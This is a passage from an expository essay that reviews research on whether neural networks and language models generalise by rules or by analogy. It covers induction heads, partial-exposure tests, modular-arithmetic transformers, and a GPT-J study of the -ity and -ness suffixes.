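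In this exact form, an induction head follows a rule, because it treats every repeated token alike, including words that were absent from the model's training data. An approximate version would match similar tokens instead of identical ones. After "umbrella: an", it would continue "ombrel:" with "an", which is analogy based on similarity. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads may do both exact and approximate matching, according to *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025).

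Researchers usually identify induction heads by giving the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and measuring how strongly each token attends to the one that followed its previous occurrence. A high score shows that a head can find exact repeats, but not how it treats items that are only similar.

### The partial-exposure test

Attention can compare items by all their properties or by just one, so researchers need a test that distinguishes the two. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) adapted one from psychology in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. Much as Pothos did, they call generalisation rule-based when it uses few features and exemplar-based when it uses many. In their illustration, green objects are "dax" and purple ones are "fep", whatever their shape. After seeing one of three sets of examples, the learner has to name a green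 circle.

| Condition | Examples | Simplest rule | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep | either | either |
| Zero shot | green diamond = dax, purple diamond = fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond = dax, purple circle = fep, purple diamond = fep | dax | either |

Only the partial-exposure condition separates the two kinds of learner. Colour alone explains all three examples and shape alone doesn't, so a learner that prefers the simplest rule answers "dax". The green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps, so both answers are equally good for a learner that goes by similarity. The cue-conflict condition shows whether the learner finds colour or shape easier to use, and the zero-shot condition measures whether it has learned about colour at all. Dasgupta and colleagues measure exemplar bias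 as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure.

Ordinary neural networks showed this bias. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained "film", the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews that did. When "film" appeared in training, but only in reviews of the opposite sentiment to those test reviews, accuracy fell to 30%. Part of the drop may have occurred because "film" was easier to learn than sentiment, since the network scored only 20% under cue conflict. But in photographs of faces, some exemplar bias remained even for pairs of features that were equally easy to learn.

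The bias can make extra data harmful. An image classifier that had to recognise men correctly classified about 60% of blond men after training on dark-haired people of both sexes and blond women. Leaving the blond women out of the training data raised this to about 75%. The correlation between hair colour and sex didn't explain the difference, because other mixtures of training data with an equally strong correlation lowered accuracy much less.

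However, the test distinguishes generalising by similarity only from applying the simplest rule. The rule "a dax is green and diamond-shaped" also fits all three partial-exposure examples, but it classifies the green circle as a fep. A network that sometimes applied this rule and sometimes the colour rule would produce the same results as one that generalised by similarity. To exclude that possibility, researchers would need to test more combinations of features or examine the network's internals.

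### Learning from weights and from context

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used the partial-exposure test to compare how transformers generalise from what they learn in training and from examples in the prompt. Each item was two lists of random-looking numbers, standing in for colour and shape. In the first experiment, the transformer learned the labels during training, and its prompt contained nothing useful. It always applied the simplest rule to the missing combination.

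In the second experiment, the transformer was first trained on prompts with freshly assigned labels, so it had to learn to read the labels from the prompt. This training didn't favour either kind of generalisation. Chan and colleagues then put the partial-exposure examples in the prompt, and the transformer predicted the two competing labels equally often. They included items with a third label so that an even split would reflect similarity and not random guessing.

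This preference for similarity changed with training. When the practice prompts contained partial-exposure examples and the correct answer always followed the rule, the transformer learned to apply the rule to new prompts too.

Chan and colleagues also tested language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that a red triangle and a red square are each a "hib" and a blue square is a "fep", and the model had to name a blue triangle. Since the largest model tended to go by colour anyway, they compared its answers with those it gave when the prompt left out the red square. Including the red square made the largest model rely more on colour, as a rule-based learner would. The same happened with shape when that was the predictive feature. The effect was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model, and the smallest model behaved almost exactly like a similarity-based learner.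 Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many regularities that depend on only a few features, and that larger models are better at picking them up.

In-weights learning doesn't follow rules in all networks, since the film-review and face classifiers also learned in their weights and showed exemplar bias. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) complicate the contrast further in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*. They gave transformers a task in which each coloured animal has a place on a five-by-five grid. The colour determines one coordinate and the animal the other. The examples cover one full row and one full column, nine of the 25 combinations, and the network has to place the other 16.

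With in-weights learning, a transformer trained on the nine examples learned them but placed the new combinations poorly. Another transformer, trained beforehand on many tasks of this kind, placed nearly all the new combinations correctly when the nine examples were in its prompt.

This appears to contradict what Chan and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. Their test requires a network to ignore one feature, whereas the grid requires it to use both and combine the results. When Russin and colleagues used a simpler task with only one relevant feature, in-weights learning generalised well, as it had for Chan and colleagues. Russin and colleagues had also trained their in-context learners on tasks with simple rules, and such training had made the transformers of Chan and colleagues follow rules.

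GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two older language models, had no special training on the grid task but also placed new combinations well from examples in the prompt. They did much worse when Russin and colleagues rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that each feature affected both coordinates. In-context learning therefore has no general bias towards similarity over rules. How a network uses examples in a prompt depends heavily on the tasks it trained on and on whether a simple rule fits the examples.

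### Arithmetic with hidden numbers

For modular arithmetic, researchers have worked out more precisely how a network uses the examples in its prompt. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on prompts made of triples *x*, *y*, *z*, where

*z* = *ax* + *by* modulo 29.

The numbers *a* and *b* stay the same throughout a prompt but are never stated in it. Each of the 29² = 841 possible pairs of *a* and *b* is a task. He and colleagues trained the transformers on some tasks and tested them on the rest.

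When trained on few tasks, the transformers memorised them. They matched the examples in the prompt to a task they knew and applied it, even to unseen values of *x* and *y*, but they failed on new tasks. With 256 or more training tasks, six-layer transformers could also solve tasks they had never seen, but they became less accurate on the training tasks. At exactly 256 tasks, the ability to solve new ones appeared during training and later faded.

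He et al. identified two methods for solving new tasks. One, Ratio Matching, uses an example whose *x* and *y* are in the same ratio as those of the new input. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 6, the arithmetic is modulo 29, and the prompt contains the example 2, 5 → 13. If the new input is 4, 10, both numbers have doubled, so the answer is 2 × 13 = 26. The match is less obvious for the input 1, 17. Multiplying 2 and 5 by 15 gives 30 and 75, which are 1 and 17 modulo 29, so the answer is 15 × 13 = 195, or 21.

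This is a kind of analogy, because the answer comes from one particular example. But an example helps only if its numbers have exactly the right ratio. Apart from 0, 0, the possible inputs fall into 30 groups, each with its own ratio, so one example covers only about 3% of inputs. Ten random examples cover about 29%, and even 31 would leave about a third of inputs without a match.

Modular Regression combines several examples. It finds multipliers *c*ᵢ that turn the examples' inputs into the new input, and applies the same multipliers to their answers:

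if Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) = (*x*, *y*), then *z* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*z*ᵢ.

Suppose the prompt also contains 1, 3 → 24. The input (5, 13) equals 2 × (2, 5) + (1, 3), so the answer is 2 × 13 + 24 = 50, or 21 modulo 29. This is correct, since 6 × 5 + 6 × 13 = 108, which is also 21 modulo 29. Two examples with different ratios are enough to answer every input this way.

Four-layer transformers used Ratio Matching with very few examples and switched to Modular Regression as the number grew. With about ten examples, they solved new tasks almost perfectly. Two-layer transformers kept using Ratio Matching and did worse, which He and colleagues attribute to their limited capacity.

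The internal representations support this account. One attention head arranged the inputs in a circle of circles, with *x* setting the position on the large circle and *y* the position on a small one. The order of the numbers followed their logarithms modulo 29, so multiplying by a constant moves every number except 0 the same number of steps. In a later layer, the four-layer transformer gave similar representations to inputs with the same ratio. In the last layer, with enough examples, it did so for inputs with the same answer. The circular structure was much less regular in transformers that couldn't solve new tasks.

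### Vaintrob's reading

Vaintrob reviewed this experiment just after proposing that networks learn by analogy. He considered three ways a language model might continue a long text in a language absent from its training data, such as Klingon. It might use a general formula to infer the text's hidden properties, or it might search for them step by step, as small transformers do in some linear regression experiments. Or it might have only heuristics, such as copying earlier patterns, that work in any context and produce the right details once there is enough text to copy from. He thought the transformers that solved new modular tasks were closest to the third, because their methods improve as more examples appear.

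Tianyu He and colleagues describe the same transformers differently from Vaintrob, writing that a network with too many tasks to memorise has to determine *a* and *b* algorithmically from the prompt. Vaintrob acknowledged that he was inferring something they had not stated and that they might disagree with him.

The two methods partly support his reading, since both compute the answer directly from the examples without calculating *a* or *b*. If a network used them, its answers would fit the formula *z* = *ax* + *by* without the network representing *a* or *b*, which resembles a meta-rule. However, its general method for combining examples would still be a rule. He and his colleagues also found an attention head in the two-layer transformer whose representation changed with the task, which suggests that the representation contained some information about *a* and *b*.

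"Heuristic" is also a doubtful description of Modular Regression, which gives exact answers from two suitable examples. The transformers may have needed about ten examples because they carried out the method imperfectly. The word fits Ratio Matching better, because each new example extends the range of inputs the method can handle. Vaintrob took the results as partial confirmation that networks can combine general heuristics into context-dependent behaviour, an idea that interested him because of his work with Jaburi. He added that the result might be specific to this mathematical setting.

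### Heads that represent abstract roles

Yang and colleagues found a mechanism in a large language model that looks much more like the application of an abstract rule. They gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern and the beginning of a third. In the ABA pattern, for instance, "lamp tree lamp" and "cup road cup" are followed by "fish moon", and the correct next word is "fish". In the other pattern, ABB, the third word repeats the second. They picked the words at random, so associations between particular words didn't help, and the model was right 95% of the time.

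They identified attention heads that carry out three steps. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last word of each example with the words before it and copy the matching word's position in the example, but hardly anything about the word itself. "Lamp" and "cup" then have nearly the same representation, which stands for the role A. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the completed examples to predict which role comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the unfinished example, here "fish", and copy it.

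To test the first step, Yang and colleagues compared prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Lamp" comes last in both "lamp tree lamp" and "tree lamp lamp", but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the heads' output from one prompt into the other moved the model's answer towards the word with the other role. When they disabled the heads they had identified, starting with the most important, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In a control experiment with other heads from the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same effect.

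The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the scores for the two kinds. But the heads for abstract roles also rely on matching, weighting and copying. The first step depends on similarity, because the model has to detect that two words are the same. It then discards the words and keeps only the pattern of matches, so the rest of the procedure works for any words. The separation isn't perfect, since the heads that represent roles also keep some information about the words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why a problem's subject matter can affect how well language models reason about its logical form.

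The evidence comes from two very simple patterns, and most of the analyses used only prompts that the model had answered correctly. It shows that a language model can represent a rule in context, but not how often models do so with ordinary text.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on the same patterns to see when such mechanisms develop. These transformers also had symbol abstraction heads, but applied the pattern differently, by rotating internal representations. To measure how much a model relied on abstract roles, Li and Webb replaced the average representation of role A with that of role B, or the reverse, and counted how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer.

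| Training data | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 50 different tokens | 0% |
| 100 tokens, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |

With 100 tokens and two patterns, the models solved new problems correctly even though swapping the roles had little effect. Li and Webb conclude that these models were using statistics about particular tokens. When training continued long after the models had become accurate, they developed abstract roles too, much as in grokking.

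In another experiment, every token had only one role in training, and the test reversed the roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with larger vocabularies passed. The network's design mattered much less. Several modified transformers and even plain multilayer perceptrons also developed abstract roles when their training data was varied enough.

### What decides which strategy a network learns

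Varied training data also favours general strategies in other experiments. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with two ideal strategies. In one setting, a prompt is a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn, and the model predicts the next colour. Training uses a limited number of urns, each with its own mixture of colours.

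Suppose there were two training urns, one 90% red and one 10% red, and the prompt shows three red balls and two blue ones. A memorising predictor bases its estimate on the two training urns alone. The first urn is nine times as likely to produce this series, so the predicted probability of red is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A generalising predictor allows for any mixture. If all mixtures start out equally likely, its estimate is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. With many more balls from an urn that is 60% red, the memorising predictor's estimate would approach 90% and the generalising predictor's would approach 60%.

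The memorising predictor is also a form of analogy. It combines the urns it has memorised, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt better. The generalising predictor follows a rule, because it applies one formula to every prompt.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers behaved much like one predictor or the other, or like a mixture of the two. They predicted the mixture from a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. After *N* steps of training on *D* tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

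η = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L*(*D*) − Δ*K*(*D*).

Here Δ*L* is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks, and Δ*K* is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence from training accumulates, and a third constant adjusts the penalty.

Early in training the penalty outweighs the accuracy term, so the transformer generalises. As *N* grows, the accuracy term can overtake the penalty, and the transformer begins to memorise. This would explain why an ability to handle new tasks sometimes appears and then fades, as it did in the experiment with hidden numbers. With more tasks, memorising is more complicated and brings less benefit, so the switch to memorising comes later. If α were ½, for example, doubling the ratio of Δ*K* to Δ*L* would make the switch take four times as long to arrive.

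After Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to part of their results, the formula predicted the transformers' answers very closely, explaining 97% of the variation on average in linear regression. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity.

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Nallamala (2025) analysed a small transformer and found that it memorised and generalised in largely independent circuits. In their account, the network's strategy depends on which circuit learns faster. Memorising takes longer when there are more tasks, so above a certain number of tasks the generalising circuit learns faster and the network generalises.

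This differs from He and colleagues' explanation for modular arithmetic, in which the network generalises because it lacks the capacity to memorise all the tasks. Both explanations predict a change of strategy as the number of tasks increases. The effect of width doesn't show which is right, because a wider network has more capacity and might also memorise faster.

Some tasks allow more than two strategies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers that predict sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. They can memorise the processes that generated their training sequences or generalise to new ones, and either way they can use the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs. Here too, a transformer trained on an intermediate number of processes can generalise for a while and then overfit.

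Learning from the prompt also affects what a network stores in its weights. Russin and colleagues point out that a network that can already predict an answer from its prompt makes little error, so training hardly changes its weights. When they blocked attention to some of the examples in the prompt, their networks learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but later remembered the training items better without a prompt. A network is therefore less likely to store a training example as an exemplar in its weights if the surrounding text already provides the answer.

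## A test with invented words

The dispute over whether networks need rules began with English verbs. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to turn verbs into their past tenses. It learned regular verbs such as *walk* and irregular ones such as *sing* with the same set of connections, and they argued that rule-like behaviour can come from a mechanism with "no explicit representation of the rule". Two years later Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique, which pointed out mistakes no speaker would make, such as *membled* for the past tense of *mail*. Their work led to an alternative, the dual-mechanism view, in which speakers form regular past tenses with a rule (add *-ed*) and keep irregular ones in memory, where similarity between words matters.

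Both sides can explain why people often accept *splang* as the past tense of the invented verb *spling*, since *spling* resembles *sing*, *ring* and *sink*. They disagree about regular verbs, but an invented regular verb like *plamp* can't show which side is right, because the rule and analogy with *camp*, *stamp* and *clamp* both produce *plamped*.

One way round this is to study a pattern that varies so much that rules and analogy often give different answers. The other is to look at how common individual regular words are. On the dual-mechanism view, memory holds *rotate* but not *rotated*, because the rule can produce *rotated* whenever a speaker needs it. How often someone has met *rotated* should then make no difference.

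### Two hundred adjectives

In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used both methods on a language model. English forms nouns from adjectives with *-ity* or *-ness*, and the choice depends partly on how the adjective ends. Adjectives in *-able* mostly take *-ity* (*availability*), and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*). Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary much more.

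The researchers chose GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, because its training text, the Pile, is public. This let them fit a rule learner and an exemplar model to the same words that GPT-J had trained on and see which better predicted its answers to new words.

For each of the four endings, they generated 50 invented adjectives, such as *tegornable*, *friquish*, *cormasive* and *momogorous*. They checked that none of the adjectives or their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. Then they compared the probabilities that GPT-J assigned to the two possible nouns, such as *cormasivity* and *cormasiveness*, after each of 12 prompts. Some prompts asked for a noun outright, while others contained little more than the adjective and an arrow. This gave 600 choices for each ending.

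The exemplar model was Nosofsky's, in which stored words influence the prediction according to their similarity to the new word, measured here by sound. The rule learner was the Minimal Generalization Learner, which Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes developed for the English past tense. It compares pairs of words and extracts what they share. It would derive the rule that *-ity* follows *-ative* from the pairs *negative*/*negativity* and *relative*/*relativity*. Adding *positive*/*positivity* widens the rule to *-tive*. Repeating such steps produces rules ranging from narrow to broad.

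It then gives each rule a reliability, which is the share of matching words that follow the rule, lowered when few words match. A rule that holds for 9 words out of 10 therefore scores lower than one that holds for 900 out of 1,000. Given a new word, the learner applies only the most reliable rule that matches. Albright and Hayes had already found in 2003 that this learner predicted people's judgements of invented verbs better than an exemplar model did.

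Hofmann and colleagues fitted each model in two versions. One counts types, so every word in the Pile has the same weight, however common it is. The other counts tokens, here meaning occurrences, so a word that appears a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of one that appears once.

### How well each model matched GPT-J

The table shows the share of GPT-J's choices that each model predicted. An asterisk marks a result significantly below the best in its row.

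| Ending | Rules, by type | Rules, by token | Exemplars, by type | Exemplars, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| *-ish* | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| *-ive* | 0.658* | 0.662 | 0.622* | **0.688** |
| *-ous* | 0.657* | 0.613* | 0.610* | **0.703** |

The first two rows are ties because every model always chose *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*. GPT-J was slightly less regular. With one prompt it preferred *turgeishity* and *prienishity*, although the Pile contains no nouns in *-ishity*. It also chose *-ness* in about 11% of its choices for adjectives in *-able*. Neither the rules nor the exemplars predicted these exceptions.

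On the two variable endings, the exemplar model that counts tokens came closest to GPT-J. The invented adjective *pepulative* shows why this model's predictions could differ from the rule learner's. The most reliable rule that matches the word adds *-ity* after *-tive*, so both versions of the rule learner predicted *pepulativity*. For real adjectives in *-lative*, the Pile has 88 nouns in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*, and the exemplar model that counts types also predicted *-ity*.

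But *manipulative* is an especially close neighbour, and the Pile contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* 26 times. It supports both endings equally when counted by type, but favours *-ness* by about 59 to 1 when counted by token. Together with other close neighbours that have frequent nouns in *-ness*, this led the token-counting exemplar model to choose *pepulativeness*, as GPT-J did.

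The overall margins are small, however. With 50 words for each ending, the exemplar model's lead over the better rule model is about two words for *-ous* and one for *-ive*, and the lead for *-ive* is not marked as significant. Even the best model predicted only about 70% of GPT-J's choices, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Some of its errors were probably unavoidable, because GPT-J's answer for a word can change with the prompt, while each of the other models gives a single answer.

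How the models counted words also mattered as much as whether they used rules or exemplars. When both models counted types, so that each distinct word counted once, the rule learner matched GPT-J better than the exemplar model did on both variable endings. The result therefore supports only the kind of analogy in which common words count for more.

It also doesn't exclude every kind of rule. The Minimal Generalization Learner is only one way to derive rules from examples and choose between them. A learner that ranked narrow rules above reliable ones, and counted tokens, might have derived the rule that *-ness* usually follows *-ipulative* and extended it to *-pulative*. It would then also have produced *pepulativeness*. Rules look more like exemplars as they become narrower, and the same difficulty arose with Vaintrob's meta-rules.

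Hofmann and colleagues write in their abstract that their findings "refute" the hypothesis that GPT-J uses rules to form these nouns. The match rates alone don't support such a strong claim. The University of Oxford's announcement of the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, had an even broader headline, about ChatGPT and language generation as a whole, although the main evidence came from GPT-J and two suffixes.

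### Frequency effects on regular words

The stronger argument against rules comes from words that GPT-J had seen in training. Hofmann and colleagues collected from the Pile 48,995 adjectives with ten different endings and tested which noun GPT-J preferred for each. It preferred the noun that was more common in the Pile 89.5% of the time.

| Ending | Agreement with the Pile |
|---|---|
| *-less* | 99.9% |
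| *-ish* | 99.5% |
| *-ing* | 98.9% |
| *-ed* | 98.6% |
| *-able* | 89.6% |
| *-ar* | 89.6% |
| *-al* | 88.4% |
| *-ic* | 86.7% |
| *-ive* | 84.2% |
| *-ous* | 78.8% |

A model could reach the high figures at the top without remembering individual words, since always choosing *-ness* would do about as well. The figure for *-ive* is more informative, because only about 65% of the nouns formed from these adjectives end in *-ity*, and a single rule for the whole class would be right only that often. To reach 84%, GPT-J needed either much finer rules or information about particular words.

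Next, the researchers tested whether frequency matters even for the regular endings. They took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured GPT-J's confidence as the log probability of the noun that occurs minus that of the noun that doesn't. They compared nouns that occur at most 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. If GPT-J formed *selfishness* by rule and stored no record of it, its confidence should be the same for rare and common nouns.

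Confidence was higher for frequent nouns, whatever the ending or prompt. The relative increase was smallest for endings that nearly always take the same suffix and largest for endings that take both suffixes more evenly. The researchers measured this mixture by its entropy, which is 0 when every noun has the same suffix and 1 when the two suffixes are equally common. In the Pile, the entropy is 0 for *-ish* and about 0.9 for *-ive*. Entropy explained 75% of the variation in how much frequency increased confidence.

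Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to analogy. If all the neighbours of a rare noun have the same suffix, GPT-J can predict the noun's suffix from them, and having seen the noun itself adds little. If the neighbours have different suffixes, GPT-J depends more on its memory of the noun. On their view, analogy produces rule-like behaviour when all the neighbours have the same suffix, so regular words need no separate mechanism.

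This is good evidence against the strict dual-mechanism view, in which regular forms leave no trace in memory. But a network could remember familiar words and still use a rule for new ones, a possibility Hofmann and colleagues mention at the start of their paper. An experiment on familiar words cannot exclude this. A language model learns to predict text, so training will raise the probability of a common word like *selfishness* whether or not the model also has a rule for producing it.

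The link with entropy doesn't exclude a rule either, because the researchers measured the relative increase in confidence. Suppose a rule contributes 4 units of confidence for a regular ending, a weaker rule contributes 1 unit for a variable ending, and memory adds 1 unit for any common noun. Confidence then rises from 4 to 5 in the regular class (25%) and from 1 to 2 in the variable class (100%). Adding a rule to a memory would therefore produce the same trend.

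The frequency effects show that GPT-J stores information about regular words, which analogy requires, but not that it uses this information when given *friquish*. A direct test, which Hofmann and colleagues did not attempt, would be to remove *manipulativeness* from the training text, retrain the model and see whether *pepulativeness* becomes less likely.

### Comparison with people

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers of English to choose between the two nouns for the invented adjectives. Eleven people judged each word, and the researchers counted the more popular noun as the human answer. All the models did well on *-able* and *-ish*. The table shows how often each model agreed with people on the variable endings.

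| | *-ive* | *-ous* |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, by type | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Rules, by type | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Exemplars, by token | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Rules, by token | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| GPT-J | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The exemplar model that counts types agreed best with people, whereas the one that counts tokens had agreed best with GPT-J. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that both people and language models generalise by analogy, but that people disregard how often each word occurs. For example, someone who knows twenty adjectives that take *-ity* and one extremely common adjective that takes *-ness* should choose *-ity* for a similar invented one, while GPT-J might choose *-ness*.

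The human answers in this comparison warrant caution because the judges often disagreed about words in *-ive* and *-ous*. The supporting information to the 2024 preprint by Hofmann and colleagues gives agreement among the judges as 0.90 for *-ish* and 0.59 for *-able*, but only 0.10 for *-ive* and 0.05 for *-ous*, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some words did produce a clear preference. All eleven judges chose *-ness* for *rebelorous*, for example, and nine chose *-ity* for *indaminous*. For many others, the majority must have been so narrow that one or two different judges could have reversed it. The leading exemplar model also beat the rule learner by only two words for *-ive* and four for *-ous*.

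The results for GPT-4 are harder still to interpret. OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities the researchers needed, so they asked GPT-4 which noun it preferred. Its training data is not public, so they had to compare GPT-4's choices with those of models fitted to the Pile. For *-ous*, the exemplar model that counts tokens matched 80% of GPT-4's choices and the better rule model matched 76%, a difference of two words. For *-ive*, the figures were 50% and 48%, no better than chance. GPT-4, the only newer model in the study, therefore gives much weaker support for analogy than GPT-J does.

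A second comparison used real words. People often find a rare word such as *precancellation* familiar because they recognise its parts. Across 19,320 English words, frequency explained 37% of the variation in people's familiarity ratings, but 75% in GPT-J's log probabilities. People rated rare words with recognisable parts as more familiar than other rare words, while GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities.

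Hofmann and colleagues take this as further evidence that GPT-J's knowledge is organised around occurrences of words rather than word types. But a language model's probabilities estimate how often a word will occur, so they should follow frequency closely. They may be a poor substitute for familiarity ratings, although the researchers note that they predict how quickly people read words.

### Words that models coin themselves

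GPT-J's predecessors also invented words without being asked. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) compared text from GPT-2 and three smaller networks with each one's training text. GPT-2 coined words such as *Swissified* and *IKEA-ness*. About 74% of the sentences from Transformer-XL, one of the smaller networks, had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence.

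These coinages show that the networks did more than repeat stored text, but not how they formed the new words. *IKEA-ness* could come from a rule that adds *-ness* to any name, or from the resemblance between its context and the contexts of similar words. The origin of *Swissified* is uncertain in the same way.

The networks also stayed close to familiar text in short stretches. In a comparison based on Wikipedia, 6% of the two-word sequences in text by people were absent from the training data, compared with 2% to 3% for the networks. For three-word sequences, the figures were 31% for people and 17% to 22% for the networks. The networks were more original than people in longer sequences, but they occasionally copied very long passages, and GPT-2 sometimes reproduced more than 1,000 words. The copied passages tended to occur many times in the training text. Three of the networks produced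 the same 100-word passage, which had occurred there 56 times. The same network can therefore both remember exact text and form new combinations, as it would on either account.

### Constructions instead of rules

Some linguists doubt that rules are the right standard. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) argue that speakers know a huge network of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function. A construction can be a single word, an idiom or a pattern with open slots. Unlike a traditional rule, it is sensitive to frequency, similarity and context.

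One example is the construction "X is the new Y", as in "50 is the new 40". People can use it to make new sentences, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil", but not every pair of nouns works. "Orange is the new oil", for instance, makes little sense. Constructions can also change the meaning of the words that fill their slots. In "three rest stops ago", a phrase about places becomes a measure of time.

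If human language works like this, a language model's failure to follow a strict rule may be a sign that it has learned the language well. Weissweiler and colleagues support their view by citing the GPT-J study, of which Leonie Weissweiler is also an author. But most of their argument is about language and how to test models, not about what happens inside a network. Their position lies between rules and pure exemplars, because they allow rule-like constructions as a limiting case and a pattern with open slots is more abstract than a stored sentence.

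They also describe an experiment that comes closer to the missing test on GPT-J. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained language models on text from which they had removed every example of a rare construction, such as "a beautiful five days". The models still learned something about it, with the help of related constructions such as "a few days". This shows that models can learn about a pattern from similar patterns, even without examples of it. The models might have extended the related phrases by analogy or learned a more general rule that covers both.

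### Evidence from 2026

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the *-ity* and *-ness* comparison with a current model whose training data is public. Several studies have used other invented words or other ways of separating examples from abstractions.

*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) concerns Spanish verbs such as *poner*. The *g* in *pongo* ("I put") also appears throughout the present subjunctive, as in *ponga* and *pongas*, but not elsewhere in the present tense. The experimenters gave transformers two forms of an invented verb and asked for a third, as an earlier study had done with 107 Spanish speakers. The networks learned the irregular pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to invented ones as people did. This result is consistent with the differences between GPT-J and people, but networks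 could differ from people in this way whether they generalise by analogy or by composed rules.

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* also used invented words, to compare models' performance across languages. Its main finding was that models do better in languages with larger communities, probably because more text is available for training. More text makes both rules and analogies easier to learn.

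Jian and Manning (2026) took a different approach, following a small version of GPT-2 through training to see whether it distinguished classes of verbs before individual verbs. Verbs like *give* and *sell*, for instance, tend to be followed by different words than *go* and *walk*. The network distinguished the classes about 50 training steps before it distinguished the verbs within each class, which suggested that it learned abstractions first.

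*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) showed that this order is poor evidence of abstraction. It applied the same criteria to simulated learners that keep a separate record for each verb and cannot generalise from one verb to another. One such learner moves smoothly from knowing nothing towards the correct probabilities for each verb, yet the classes still separated first in 85% of its runs.

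Even a pure memoriser can meet the criterion for separating classes well before the one for separating individual verbs, because only the second requires a minimum distance. Two classes count as separate once enough verbs are more similar to their own class than to the other, however small the distances. Verbs within a class count as separate only when the average distance between them exceeds a fixed threshold, and early in learning all distances are tiny. A second simulated learner, which reacts to each observation, could meet either criterion first, depending on how strongly it reacted.

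These simulations show only that the order of learning can't rule out an exemplar account of GPT-2. Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether the distinction makes sense for a network, since the same weights hold both what is particular to a word and what it shares with its class. They trace this idea to Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network.

The evidence most favourable to rules comes from the choice between "a" and "an". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested this choice in three families of language models, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The experimenters constructed 500 artificial embeddings for each model instead of spelling out invented words like *ombrel*. These embeddings were about as far from the average embedding as real words are, but were not close to any particular word. Their similarity to the nearest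 real word averaged between 0.17 and 0.24, compared with about 0.7 for real words, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

The experimenters then shifted these embeddings between a point typical of words beginning with a consonant and one typical of words beginning with a vowel. Near the consonant end, the models chose "a" for almost all of them, and near the vowel end they chose "an" for most. The switch was nearly all-or-nothing. Since the embeddings had no close neighbours among real words, the choice seems to have depended mainly on one property, whether the first sound was a consonant or a vowel.

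This is how a rule would behave, although Pothos would call it similarity on a single property. The model could also be using something like a rule for a highly regular choice such as "a" or "an", and analogy where the language varies, a division that Hofmann and colleagues rejected. But an artificial embedding already represents the initial sound. With a real nonce word such as *ombrel*, the model first has to infer that sound from the spelling, and it might do so by comparing the word with others it has learned.

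## A test with arithmetic

Arithmetic allows a more direct experiment than invented words, with which researchers could only compare a network's answers with those of rule learners and exemplar models. Researchers can train a network on nearly every sum in a table, leave out a block of similar sums, and then test it on those. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried this with several language models in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*.

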